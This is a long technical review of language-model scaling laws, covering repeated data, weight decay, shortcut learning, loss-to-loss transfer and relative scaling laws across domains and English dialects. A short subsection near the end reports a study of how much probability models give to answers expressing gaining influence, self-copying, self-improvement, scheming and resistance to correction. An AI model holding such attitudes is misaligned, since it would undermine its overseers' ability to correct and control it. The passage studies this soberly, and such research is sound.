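Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm as a separate term. Repeated tokens keep reducing the Chinchilla data term, but each extra epoch also adds an overfitting penalty, which is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, extended this law to ensembles, which average the predictions of M separately trained models:

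$$L = L_{\text{Chinchilla}}(N, UR) + L_{\text{overfit}} - L_{\text{ensemble}}$$

The first term is the Chinchilla equation, with all UR processed tokens counted as data. The other two are

$$L_{\text{overfit}} = P\,\frac{N^{\kappa}}{U^{\gamma\kappa}}\,(R-1)^{\delta}, \qquad L_{\text{ensemble}} = F\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{\mu}N^{-\nu}U^{-\epsilon}R^{-\rho}$$

where P, F and the Greek exponents are fitted constants. The overfitting penalty vanishes when R = 1, so the law attaches no such penalty to a large model that sees each token once. The gain from ensembling vanishes for a single model.

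A larger model can be the better choice even though it overfits faster on repeated text. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the predicted optimum is 950 million parameters and seven epochs under Muennighoff and colleagues' law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under Lovelace and colleagues' law. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one.

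### Weight decay

How badly a large model overfits also depends on weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient of their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the effect of model size depends on weight decay. They trained models on 200 million tokens and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. With standard weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. When they also tuned weight decay, the best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the standard value, and loss fell steadily with size up to 1.4 billion parameters.

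Baron and colleagues turned this into a formula. They searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and epochs, with models of 30 to 398 million parameters and 25 to 400 million unique tokens. The best weight decay grew as

$$\lambda \propto U^{-0.870} N^{0.398} R^{0.660}$$

A model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times the weight decay, and doubling the number of epochs requires about 1.6 times as much. On 100 million tokens with fixed settings, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 nats at 10¹⁹ operations and rose with more compute. Adjusting the settings with scale delayed this rise but did not prevent it. With ensembles as well, the loss kept falling, to below 3.20 nats at 10²⁰ operations.

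These are very small datasets by current standards. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extrapolates the law to 5 trillion tokens and arrives at an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters in total as the Chinchilla rule gives. This forecast is very speculative, because the dataset would be 12,500 times larger than the largest one used to fit the law. The finding that larger models need more weight decay when trained on repeated text is much better supported.

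Whether larger models tolerate less repetition also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with training on the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss was nearly proportional to

$$z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

where N here includes the embeddings. On a fixed corpus, z rises with model size, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the unique data in step with the model, the best number of epochs barely moved. Yan et al. (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, similarly found that how often one can repeat text at little cost depends on the size and distribution of the dataset, so four epochs isn't a universal limit.

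Repetition can also happen by accident, when some passages appear many times in a corpus. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that repetition does the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, roughly when the model has nearly memorised the repeated passages. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* confirms this pattern under Chinchilla-style training and finds that the most harmful number of repeats follows a power law in model size.

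These experiments could measure overfitting with held-out text from the training corpus, because text the model hasn't seen is enough to expose it.

### Two sets of models with the same scaling law

Held-out text from the same corpus isn't enough to reveal a shortcut. Suppose that reviews on a shop's website end with either "happy" or "unhappy", equally often, and that satisfied customers tend to borrow phrases from the shop's advertising. One developer's models predict the last word from what the review says about the product. Another developer's models predict it from the advertising phrases. In both cases, larger models pick up their evidence more reliably, so the small, medium and large models favour the right word 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Each model gives the word it favours a probability equal to its success rate.

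On a new website, happy and unhappy customers use the advertising phrases equally often, but their comments about the products are as informative as before. The losses below, in nats, are for the last word only.

| Model size | Original website, both developers | New website, models using content | New website, models using phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
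| Large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.20 |

On the original website, the two sets of models have identical losses at every size, so any scaling law fitted to those losses has the same constants for both. On the new website, the models that use phrases get worse with size, while the others improve. The models that use phrases all have a loss above 0.69, which is what they would get by giving each label a probability of one half, and the largest does worst because it is the most confident. Testing on more reviews from the original website would not distinguish the two sets, because the phrases predict the label just as well in those reviews.

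Real models can use both kinds of evidence, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a model combines content and phrases correctly, and each is right 90% of the time with independent errors. Its loss on the original website is 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the large model that uses content alone. On the new website, its loss rises to 0.57, while the content model's stays at 0.33. Anyone who chose between them by held-out loss on the original website would pick the wrong model for the new one.

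### Equal scores in practice

Something similar happens with real language data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, the entailment dataset with the negation cue. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial values of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI pairs.

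McCoy and colleagues then used pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence does not entail the second, but a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. This spread was almost invisible in the in-distribution scores. Those scores are accuracies, however, and two models with the same accuracy can still differ somewhat in loss.

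Models trained from scratch to predict text show a similar split. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", but they give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Across 80 training runs per setting, scores on sentences where the rules give different results formed two clusters. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that the rule a model learns depends largely on its training data, though some data mixtures gave different results from one run to the next.

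*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in medical imaging and several other fields. The paper calls this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can return many models that are equally good on held-out data but behave differently in use.

The evidence that loss can mislead is more mixed for larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compares models trained further on a new language with and without some English text. Validation perplexity was similar, but the models trained without English did much worse on tasks given through worked examples in the prompt. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with almost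 the same loss, though the study used simplified datasets and mostly did not test under a distribution shift.

By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve relating validation loss to average benchmark performance. Loss is clearly a useful guide to average performance on ordinary benchmarks. But those benchmarks were not designed to test cases where a cue points to the wrong answer, so their average could easily miss a failure that appears only in such cases.

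### Different claims, different tests

One can test whether larger models overfit by training several sizes on the same limited text, tuning the weight decay for each, and comparing their losses on new text from the same source. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this tuning will remove much of the apparent harm from size.

Testing whether larger models use shortcuts more requires comparing models of different sizes on a test set where the cue no longer predicts the answer. Each size needs several runs, because otherwise variation between runs, like the spread McCoy and colleagues found, could look like an effect of scale. Comparing models with equal in-distribution loss also helps separate differences in reliance on the cue from general differences in skill.

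Overfitting and shortcuts also need different remedies. More text from the same source reduces overfitting, but it also contains more examples of the cue behind the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets contain many systematic patterns that a model can use as shortcuts.

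## The view that gains in loss carry over to other text

If a larger model better predicts text like its training data, the simplest expectation is that it will also better predict other text. Anyone who ranks models by a single loss figure relies on this to some degree. For example, Pachocki's proposal to compare developers by perplexity would be of little use if a lower loss on one test text did not carry over at all to the text people give the models. The evidence for this expectation is good for ordinary text, and researchers have expressed the relationship in equations.

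### Tests on books, Wikipedia and web pages

Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on WebText2 and then measured their loss on four other collections: Books Corpus, English Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and a set of publicly available Internet books. On all four, loss fell smoothly as the models grew, in parallel with the loss on WebText2.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether anything besides the WebText2 loss affected the loss on other text. A large model partway through training can have the same WebText2 loss as a smaller model that has finished. When they compared such models, the losses on other text were also about the same, so neither the length of training nor closeness to convergence made a visible difference. Depth also had no effect among models with about 1.5 billion parameters. The only anomaly was a 12-layer model that overfitted the Internet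 books. They reported its loss from an earlier point in training and said they had not seen such overfitting in other experiments.

The comparison at equal loss supports the view better than the parallel curves do. On average, the large, partly trained model did no worse on books than the small, fully trained one, which suggests that size itself does not make a model depend on peculiarities of WebText2. But the models were small by current standards, and all four collections consist largely of general prose, much of it similar to what people link to on Reddit.

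*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a 2020 study of images, video and mathematics, reports similar regularities outside prose, including scaling laws for mathematical problem solving that cover problems beyond the training distribution.

### Constant difference or constant ratio

Kaplan and colleagues made three different claims about the gap between WebText2 and the other collections. They called it a "roughly constant offset in the loss" in their summary and a small offset that grows very slowly in a figure caption. In the main text, they described the losses as power laws in N with a "nearly identical power". Two power laws with the same exponent are parallel lines on log-log axes, so the ratio of the two losses is constant and the difference between them shrinks as both fall.

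The table starts from Kaplan and colleagues' size law for WebText2 and an invented gap of 0.40 nats at one million parameters.

| Parameters | WebText2 loss | Other text, constant difference | Other text, constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 4.42 (gap 0.40) | 4.42 (gap 0.40) |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 3.23 (gap 0.40) | 3.11 (gap 0.28) |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.78 (gap 0.40) | 2.61 (gap 0.24) |

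If the ratio between the loss on other text and the loss on WebText2 stays constant, a model a thousand times larger closes about 40% of the gap between them. If the difference stays constant instead, the gap rises from 10% to 17% of the WebText2 loss because that loss falls while the gap stays the same size.

A constant difference in loss is easy to confuse with a slightly smaller exponent on a chart. Over this range, a constant difference of 0.40 nats looks much like a power law with an exponent of 0.067 instead of 0.076, and one could fairly call those exponents nearly identical. An exponent of 0.065 would make the gap grow slightly, to 0.44. On logarithmic axes, a gap that stays at 0.40 nats seems to widen because it becomes a larger share of the loss. A roughly constant difference in nats therefore fits all three descriptions best.

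Part of any such gap may exist only because some kinds of text are harder to predict. Kaplan and colleagues did not train models on the other collections to measure how large that part is.

### The loss-to-loss law

Brandfonbrener and colleagues did train on several collections, and they replaced the constant offset with a more flexible equation. For a model trained on source 0 and tested on source 1, their loss-to-loss law is

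$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_{1|0}$$

Here L₀ is the model's loss on its training source and L₁ is its loss on the other text. E₀ is the irreducible loss on the training source, and E₁|₀ is the loss on the other text that a model trained only on that source would approach with unlimited parameters and data. K and κ are fitted constants. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the equation a shifted power law because it subtracts E₀ and adds E₁|₀.

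It follows from ordinary scaling laws. Suppose only model size varies, and both losses approach their floors as power laws:

$$L_0 - E_0 = aN^{-\alpha_0}, \qquad L_1 - E_{1|0} = bN^{-\alpha_1}$$

Solving the first equation for N and substituting into the second gives the loss-to-loss law, with κ = α₁/α₀ and K = b/a^κ. So κ measures how quickly the other loss approaches its floor relative to the training loss. If κ is above 1, successive equal falls in the training loss bring smaller and smaller falls in the other loss. If κ is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones.

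Kaplan and colleagues' offset can be read as a constant difference or a constant ratio between the two losses, and both are special cases of this relation. If the difference is constant, then K = κ = 1 and the gap is E₁|₀ − E₀ at every size. If the ratio is a constant r, then κ = 1, K = r and E₁|₀ = rE₀.

The law is stronger when data vary as well as size, because it then implies that models with the same training loss should fall on the same curve even if their mixes of N and D are quite different. The Chinchilla equation keeps its form when one loss is converted into another only if κ is exactly 1, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues used Kaplan and colleagues' combined equation for N and D and added a loss floor.

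The researchers trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. FineWeb consists of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu of educational pages selected from it. SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus are mixtures, ProofPile 2 is mostly mathematical and scientific text, and StarCoder is computer code. They tested the models on the other datasets and on eleven multiple-choice tasks, which were seven question sets and four divisions of MMLU. For the tasks, they measured the loss on the words of the correct answer when it follows the question as ordinary text, rather than counting right answers.

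#### A worked example

For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the floor E₀ is 1.97. HellaSwag, a task about how a short everyday passage continues, has fitted constants K = 0.93, κ = 1.08 and E₁|₀ = 2.12. A model with a training loss of 2.47 is 0.50 above the floor, so its predicted HellaSwag loss is 0.93 × 0.50^1.08 + 2.12 ≈ 0.44 + 2.12 = 2.56.

ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, has very different constants: K = 4.68, κ = 0.36 and E₁|₀ = 0.07.

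| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Predicted loss on HellaSwag | Predicted loss on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 3.56 | 5.49 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |
| 1.97 (the floor) | 2.12 | 0.07 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' scaling law for FineWeb-Edu predicts a best loss close to that in the second row at the largest compute budget they used for fitting, and a loss close to that in the third row for a 3.3-billion-parameter model they held out for testing.

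The loss on HellaSwag follows the training loss almost exactly as Kaplan and colleagues described. The gap between the two is 0.09 nats in the first two rows, 0.11 in the third, and 0.15 at the floor. On ARC-Easy, when the training loss falls by 0.01, the task loss falls by about 0.013 in the first row and 0.041 in the third. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that tasks like ARC-Easy resemble rare material in the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn to fit.

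The last ARC-Easy figure is unreliable because the curve is extremely steep near the floor and the floor itself is uncertain. The same 88 runs give an E₀ of 1.97 under one equation and 2.00 under the Chinchilla equation. With the other constants unchanged, that small revision lowers the ARC-Easy prediction in the third row from 2.91 to 2.78. Refitting K and κ would offset some of the difference, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that many of their fits fail because the floor is poorly estimated.

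#### Extrapolation to larger models

To test the law beyond the fitted range, they trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset with 10²¹ operations, about 20 times the largest budget used for fitting. The fitted curves were mostly accurate for these models, though results on tasks other than HellaSwag were noisier.

A harder test was to predict the task loss of a large model on a new dataset, using a few small runs on that dataset and earlier results from FineWeb-Edu. Loss-to-loss prediction from the FineWeb-Edu training loss gave average errors of 1.6% on HellaSwag, 2.8% on the humanities part of MMLU, 6.4% on its science part and 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Extending the trend in compute gave 1.7%, 4.4%, 5.9% and 14.3%. Loss-to-loss prediction was more accurate on every task except the science part of MMLU, though only barely on HellaSwag.

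The same form of equation also relates the losses of two models of equal size and training length, each tested on the dataset it was trained on. Across all pairs of datasets, κ lay between 0.88 and 1.13. The equation can be used to transfer a scaling law from one dataset to another with only eight new training runs. The transferred law explained the losses nearly as well as a law fitted to all 88 runs. A law fitted to the eight runs alone did worse, in one case much worse.

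The regular relationship between code and English is surprising. Brandfonbrener and colleagues guess that each contains some of the other, or that models trained on either may learn features with similar statistical properties, but they did not test these explanations.

### Uneven gains across narrower domains

Results on a few large collections of text can hide variation within them. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) splits English text and code into 546 domains, such as a single Reddit forum or programming language. It compares three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models, from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters. Each increase in size lowered the loss on every domain. This is very broad support for the view, although the Pythia training text had not been cleared of test passages, so some of the gains could come from memorisation.

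However, the gains were far from equal. For a tenfold increase in size, log loss typically fell about twice as much on the most improved domain as on the least improved one. The "nearly identical power" that Kaplan and colleagues found across four collections does not hold at this finer level.

Longer training lowered loss across domains less reliably than greater model size did. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different corpus, and compared their losses after about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens. Loss rose on 65 domains for the model trained on C4 and on 43 for the one trained on mC4, a similar collection of filtered web pages. The other four models had six such cases in total.

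In one extreme case, the C4 model's perplexity reached 391,171 on a collection of scientific papers. That is a loss of 12.9 nats, which is worse than uniform guessing. The papers contained a lot of LaTeX, the markup that scientists use for formulas, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that C4's filters had removed all such markup. On an overlapping set of papers that had been processed differently, a model could have a perplexity of just 14. A constant penalty for unfamiliar text describes cases like this poorly.

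### Fine-tuning on the new text

So far the models have only been tested on the new text, but developers often have a little of it to train on. They fine-tune an existing model by continuing its training on that smaller dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) asked how much more of the new text a model would need to perform as well without the original training. They compared models trained on English text and then Python code with models of the same size trained only on Python.

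Their measure is the effective data transferred, D_T: the additional Python that the second kind of model would need to match the loss of the first. It followed

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N excludes embeddings. For English to Python, k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. (The exponents are unrelated to α and β in the Chinchilla equation.)

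For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. The measured value was closer to 1,000 times, so the formula is only approximate for individual models. Since β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger increases D_T about as much as collecting 100 times as much fine-tuning data. With a small fixed amount of Python, increasing model size eventually stopped helping models trained from scratch, but it continued to help models pretrained on English.

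Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from Python already present in the English text. For their larger models, the benefit before any fine-tuning was about what one would expect if Python made up 0.3% of the text, so they added that much. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective amount of data. The effective amount increased 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from the English.

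The law holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce. When Python data were plentiful, small models pretrained on English ended up worse than those trained from scratch, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They did not tune their settings for fine-tuning and tested only Python as a target, so the exponents may not apply to other pairs of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers an equation that predicts the loss directly:

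$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one and f is the number of fine-tuning examples. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G untouched. If G is above zero, some of the excess loss will disappear only with more fine-tuning data.

### Remaining gaps, accuracy and misleading cues

None of these laws implies that a gap closes with scale. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated the loss floor on HellaSwag for each training dataset, and got 2.08 for FineWeb, 2.39 for ProofPile 2 and 2.48 for StarCoder. A model trained on unlimited code would therefore still be 0.40 nats worse than one trained on unlimited web pages. Models trained on datasets with little or no code had κ above 1 when tested on StarCoder, so further progress in English helped less and less with code. *LLMs on the Line* reports that the training data largely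 determine these curves, while model size and architecture generally matter little.

Gains in loss also do not translate directly into accuracy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the share of wrong answers, but it was systematically off on some tasks because a weak model's error levels off at the rate for random guessing. Training after the next-token stage can also raise performance without changing the original loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimated that openly released reasoning models' scores on a general capability index rise about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as they do among the best such models. The estimate was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or mixed data.

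A larger model can have a lower average loss and still predict some tokens less well. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a lower loss than the 7-billion-parameter one on 8.5% to 32.1% of distinct tokens, depending on the source. Most of these were rare tokens, which barely affect the average because the most common 5% of distinct tokens account for about half of the total loss.

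When K and κ are both positive, as in the fits that Brandfonbrener and colleagues list, L₁ always falls when L₀ falls, so the loss-to-loss law cannot describe a full reversal. For the hypothetical shop-review models that relied on advertising phrases, L₁ would rise as L₀ fell. Books, code and science questions differ from web pages in many ways, but nobody chose them so that the patterns a model had learned would lead it to the wrong answer.

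## The view that training data decide which gaps close

Models trained on code and models trained on web pages approach different loss floors on the same test text, so scale alone won't make their losses equal. Some researchers think this pattern is general. They argue that the training text determines the curve relating a model's loss on similar text to its loss on other text, and that adding parameters or compute mostly moves the model along that curve. On this view, a developer who wants to close a particular gap should change the data rather than wait for a bigger model. The idea comes from research on image classifiers.

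### Image classifiers on a line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of their 213 test conditions was ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that co-author Benjamin Recht and others had collected earlier by following the original procedure. The 78 standard classifiers all did worse on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on both sets. But accuracy on the old set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly, with the classifiers falling along a straight line when plotted on suitably stretched axes.

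The line helps to separate robustness from general skill. Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 75% after the shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better after the shift, but it also loses 14 points where the other loses 5. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are classifier f's accuracies before and after the shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁. A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

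Most techniques meant to make classifiers robust left them close to the line on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped with several such shifts, and the gains were small. Some classifiers trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 percentage points above the line. A large dataset alone wasn't enough, since of two classifiers that used the same Google collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below it.

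*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to tasks such as classifying satellite images and wildlife photographs. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images from the same source moved it along the line without shifting the line, even for models trained on 1% of the original images. Pretraining on a different source sometimes put models on a new line, as it did for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images.

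The pattern has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue from a new hospital, models that scored about 95% on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can make the correlation negative, so that models that do better in-distribution do worse out-of-distribution. They found that shortcuts can have the same effect. The line holds across many shifts, but one can't assume it will hold for a new one.

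### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and fitted the loss-to-loss law to each training set-up. Then they changed one factor, such as the tokenizer, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. The table gives the area between the fitted curves, with losses measured in bits per byte over a range from 0 to 2.

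| Factor changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Dividing the area between two curves by the width of the range gives the average distance between them, which is 0.11 bits per byte when the data change and about 0.01 when anything else does. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

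The result for architecture is striking because Llama and Mamba have such different designs. Llama is a transformer, which can directly use every earlier token in its context, while Mamba compresses earlier text into a running summary. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens.

| Model | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
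|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 5.33 |

All four models predict FineWeb-Edu about equally well, but those trained on C4 are better at HellaSwag's everyday passages and worse at MMLU's exam questions, whichever architecture they use.

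Architecture isn't irrelevant for every task. When the researchers trained both designs on FineWeb-Edu, each had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. The main comparisons used losses averaged over several tests, which would hide a difference like this. (A single pair of runs could also differ by chance.)

The evidence on size is also narrower than the number of checkpoints suggests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with 59 to 420 million parameters, on no more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They added public models with up to 20 billion parameters, but did not choose how those were trained. One group of public models fell clearly off the expected curves. The researchers suspect weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to score them at the end, but they did not test this. They also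 cite a method that gradually deepens a model during training and changes how loss translates into accuracy. Data may be the main influence among ordinary training choices, but other influences are possible.

### Relative scaling laws

A loss-to-loss curve shows how two losses move together. For a question such as whether a model's disadvantage on Nigerian English shrinks with scale, it is more direct to follow the ratio of the losses. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, proposed an equation for this. They assume that the error on each test set follows a power law in scale F, which can be compute, parameters or tokens:

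$$E_{\text{base}}(F) = \alpha_b F^{-\beta_b}, \qquad E_{\text{other}}(F) = \alpha_o F^{-\beta_o}$$

The baseline is the test set on which models usually do best, such as US English. Dividing the other error by the baseline error gives the relative scaling law:

$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{other}}(F)}{E_{\text{base}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha_o}{\alpha_b}, \quad \Delta\beta = \beta_b - \beta_o$$

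The constant γ sets the initial disparity, and Δβ determines how it changes. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative, because the other error falls faster, and widens if Δβ is positive. The ratio is a power law, so fitting it is no harder than fitting an ordinary scaling law.

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. CommonPile contains openly licensed and public-domain text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM Baseline consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with synthetic rewordings of them. At each budget, the researchers trained models of several sizes and used the best one.

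#### School and university subjects

On MMLU, models did best on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The other subjects started well behind and mostly caught up.

| Training corpus | Humanities gap, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations | Social sciences gap | Miscellaneous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% to under 5% | 16% to under 5% | 19% to under 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% to 12% | 8% to 2% | 4% to none |
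| Nemotron-CC | 21% to 4% | 9% to none | 8% to none |

Held and colleagues stress that the gaps narrowed on all three corpora, which favours scale over data as the explanation. But the data affected how far they narrowed. Models trained on DCLM Baseline and Nemotron-CC started with the same humanities gap, and after a hundredfold increase in compute, the gap was three times as large for the DCLM Baseline models as for the Nemotron-CC models.

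These gaps may not settle at zero, either. On Nemotron-CC, STEM loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 and humanities loss from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio G therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a Δβ of about −0.048. If that trend continued, humanities loss would fall below STEM loss at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and the gap would then widen in the other direction. The equation has no term for irreducible loss, so the ratio it predicts never levels off. It describes the direction of change over the tested range, but its long-range forecasts are unreliable.

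#### Regional varieties of English

Held and colleagues tested regional English with the written part of the International Corpus of English, a consistently gathered collection of about a million words per country. Loss fell for every country as compute grew, but the gaps with US English moved in different directions. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada and barely changed for Singapore. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lanka.

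These are changes in a ratio, which can widen while the difference in loss stays the same, as with Kaplan and colleagues' offset. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because, when loss is already low, small differences in it can matter more for what a model can do.

The direction of change followed the number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was collected. Across ten countries, the correlation between this number and the slope was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training corpus. The size of the gap in small models was not clearly related to the number of speakers. This fits the view that training data determine which gaps close, if more people online means more training text in their variety. However, the researchers did not count how much Nigerian or Canadian text the corpora contain. Canadian English is also very similar to US English, so progress on US English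 would help with Canadian English even if Canadians wrote little of the training text.

Small models can give a misleading ranking of dialects. Models trained on CommonPile did slightly worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English at small training budgets, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Held and colleagues also report gaps of about 2% for Singapore and 5% for Nigeria at 10²⁰ operations. The slopes they report are consistent with the reversal, but the three-point difference looks too large, because at those slopes the gaps could move apart by only about 0.2 points between the two budgets.

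#### Statements about risky behaviour

Held and colleagues applied the method to tests that measure the probability a model assigns to answers expressing risky attitudes. With more compute, models assigned more probability to answers about gaining influence, copying themselves and improving themselves. Answers that expressed scheming or resistance to correction did not become noticeably more likely, and on two corpora resistance became less likely. The difference between these two groups of answers was small on CommonPile and larger on the two web-based corpora, so the training data mattered here too.

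All the average probabilities were between about 49% and 53%, close to a coin toss. The models had also been trained only to predict the next token. The results are therefore very little evidence of how a finished assistant would behave.

### Does size matter apart from the data?

Held and colleagues also separated the effects of model size and training tokens on regional English. When they increased size with a fixed number of tokens, the gaps changed much as they had in the main experiment. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens lowered loss for every country but hardly changed the relative gaps.

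Their paper gives two figures for the fixed number of tokens, 10 billion in the text and about 500 million in a caption. The 10 billion figure must be right, because with C = 6ND and the budgets they used, it gives models with 17 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which matches the sizes in their chart. With 500 million tokens, the models would have needed 330 million to 33 billion parameters.

The result seems to contradict *LLMs on the Line*. If models of all sizes lie on one loss-to-loss curve, two models with equal loss on US English should also have equal loss on Nigerian English, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more tokens.

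Part of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether models of different sizes lie on the same curve, while Held and colleagues asked how a ratio changes with scale. The ratio can change along a single curve. For example, if loss on Nigerian English is always 0.05 bits per byte higher than on US English, the gap is 4.5% when the US loss is 1.10 and 6.3% when it is 0.80. A larger model then has a wider relative gap even though size has no effect on the curve.

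This can't fully explain why extra tokens left the gaps unchanged, because on a single curve any fall in loss should change the ratio. But extra tokens probably lowered the loss much less than extra model size did. According to the refitted Chinchilla equation, going from 4 billion to 400 billion tokens lowers a 40-million-parameter model's loss by about 0.5 nats, while a hundredfold increase in size at 10 billion tokens lowers it by about 1.2 nats. The gaps should therefore shift less than half as much with tokens as with size. They should still shift somewhat, but Held and colleagues describe the lines as almost perfectly parallel.

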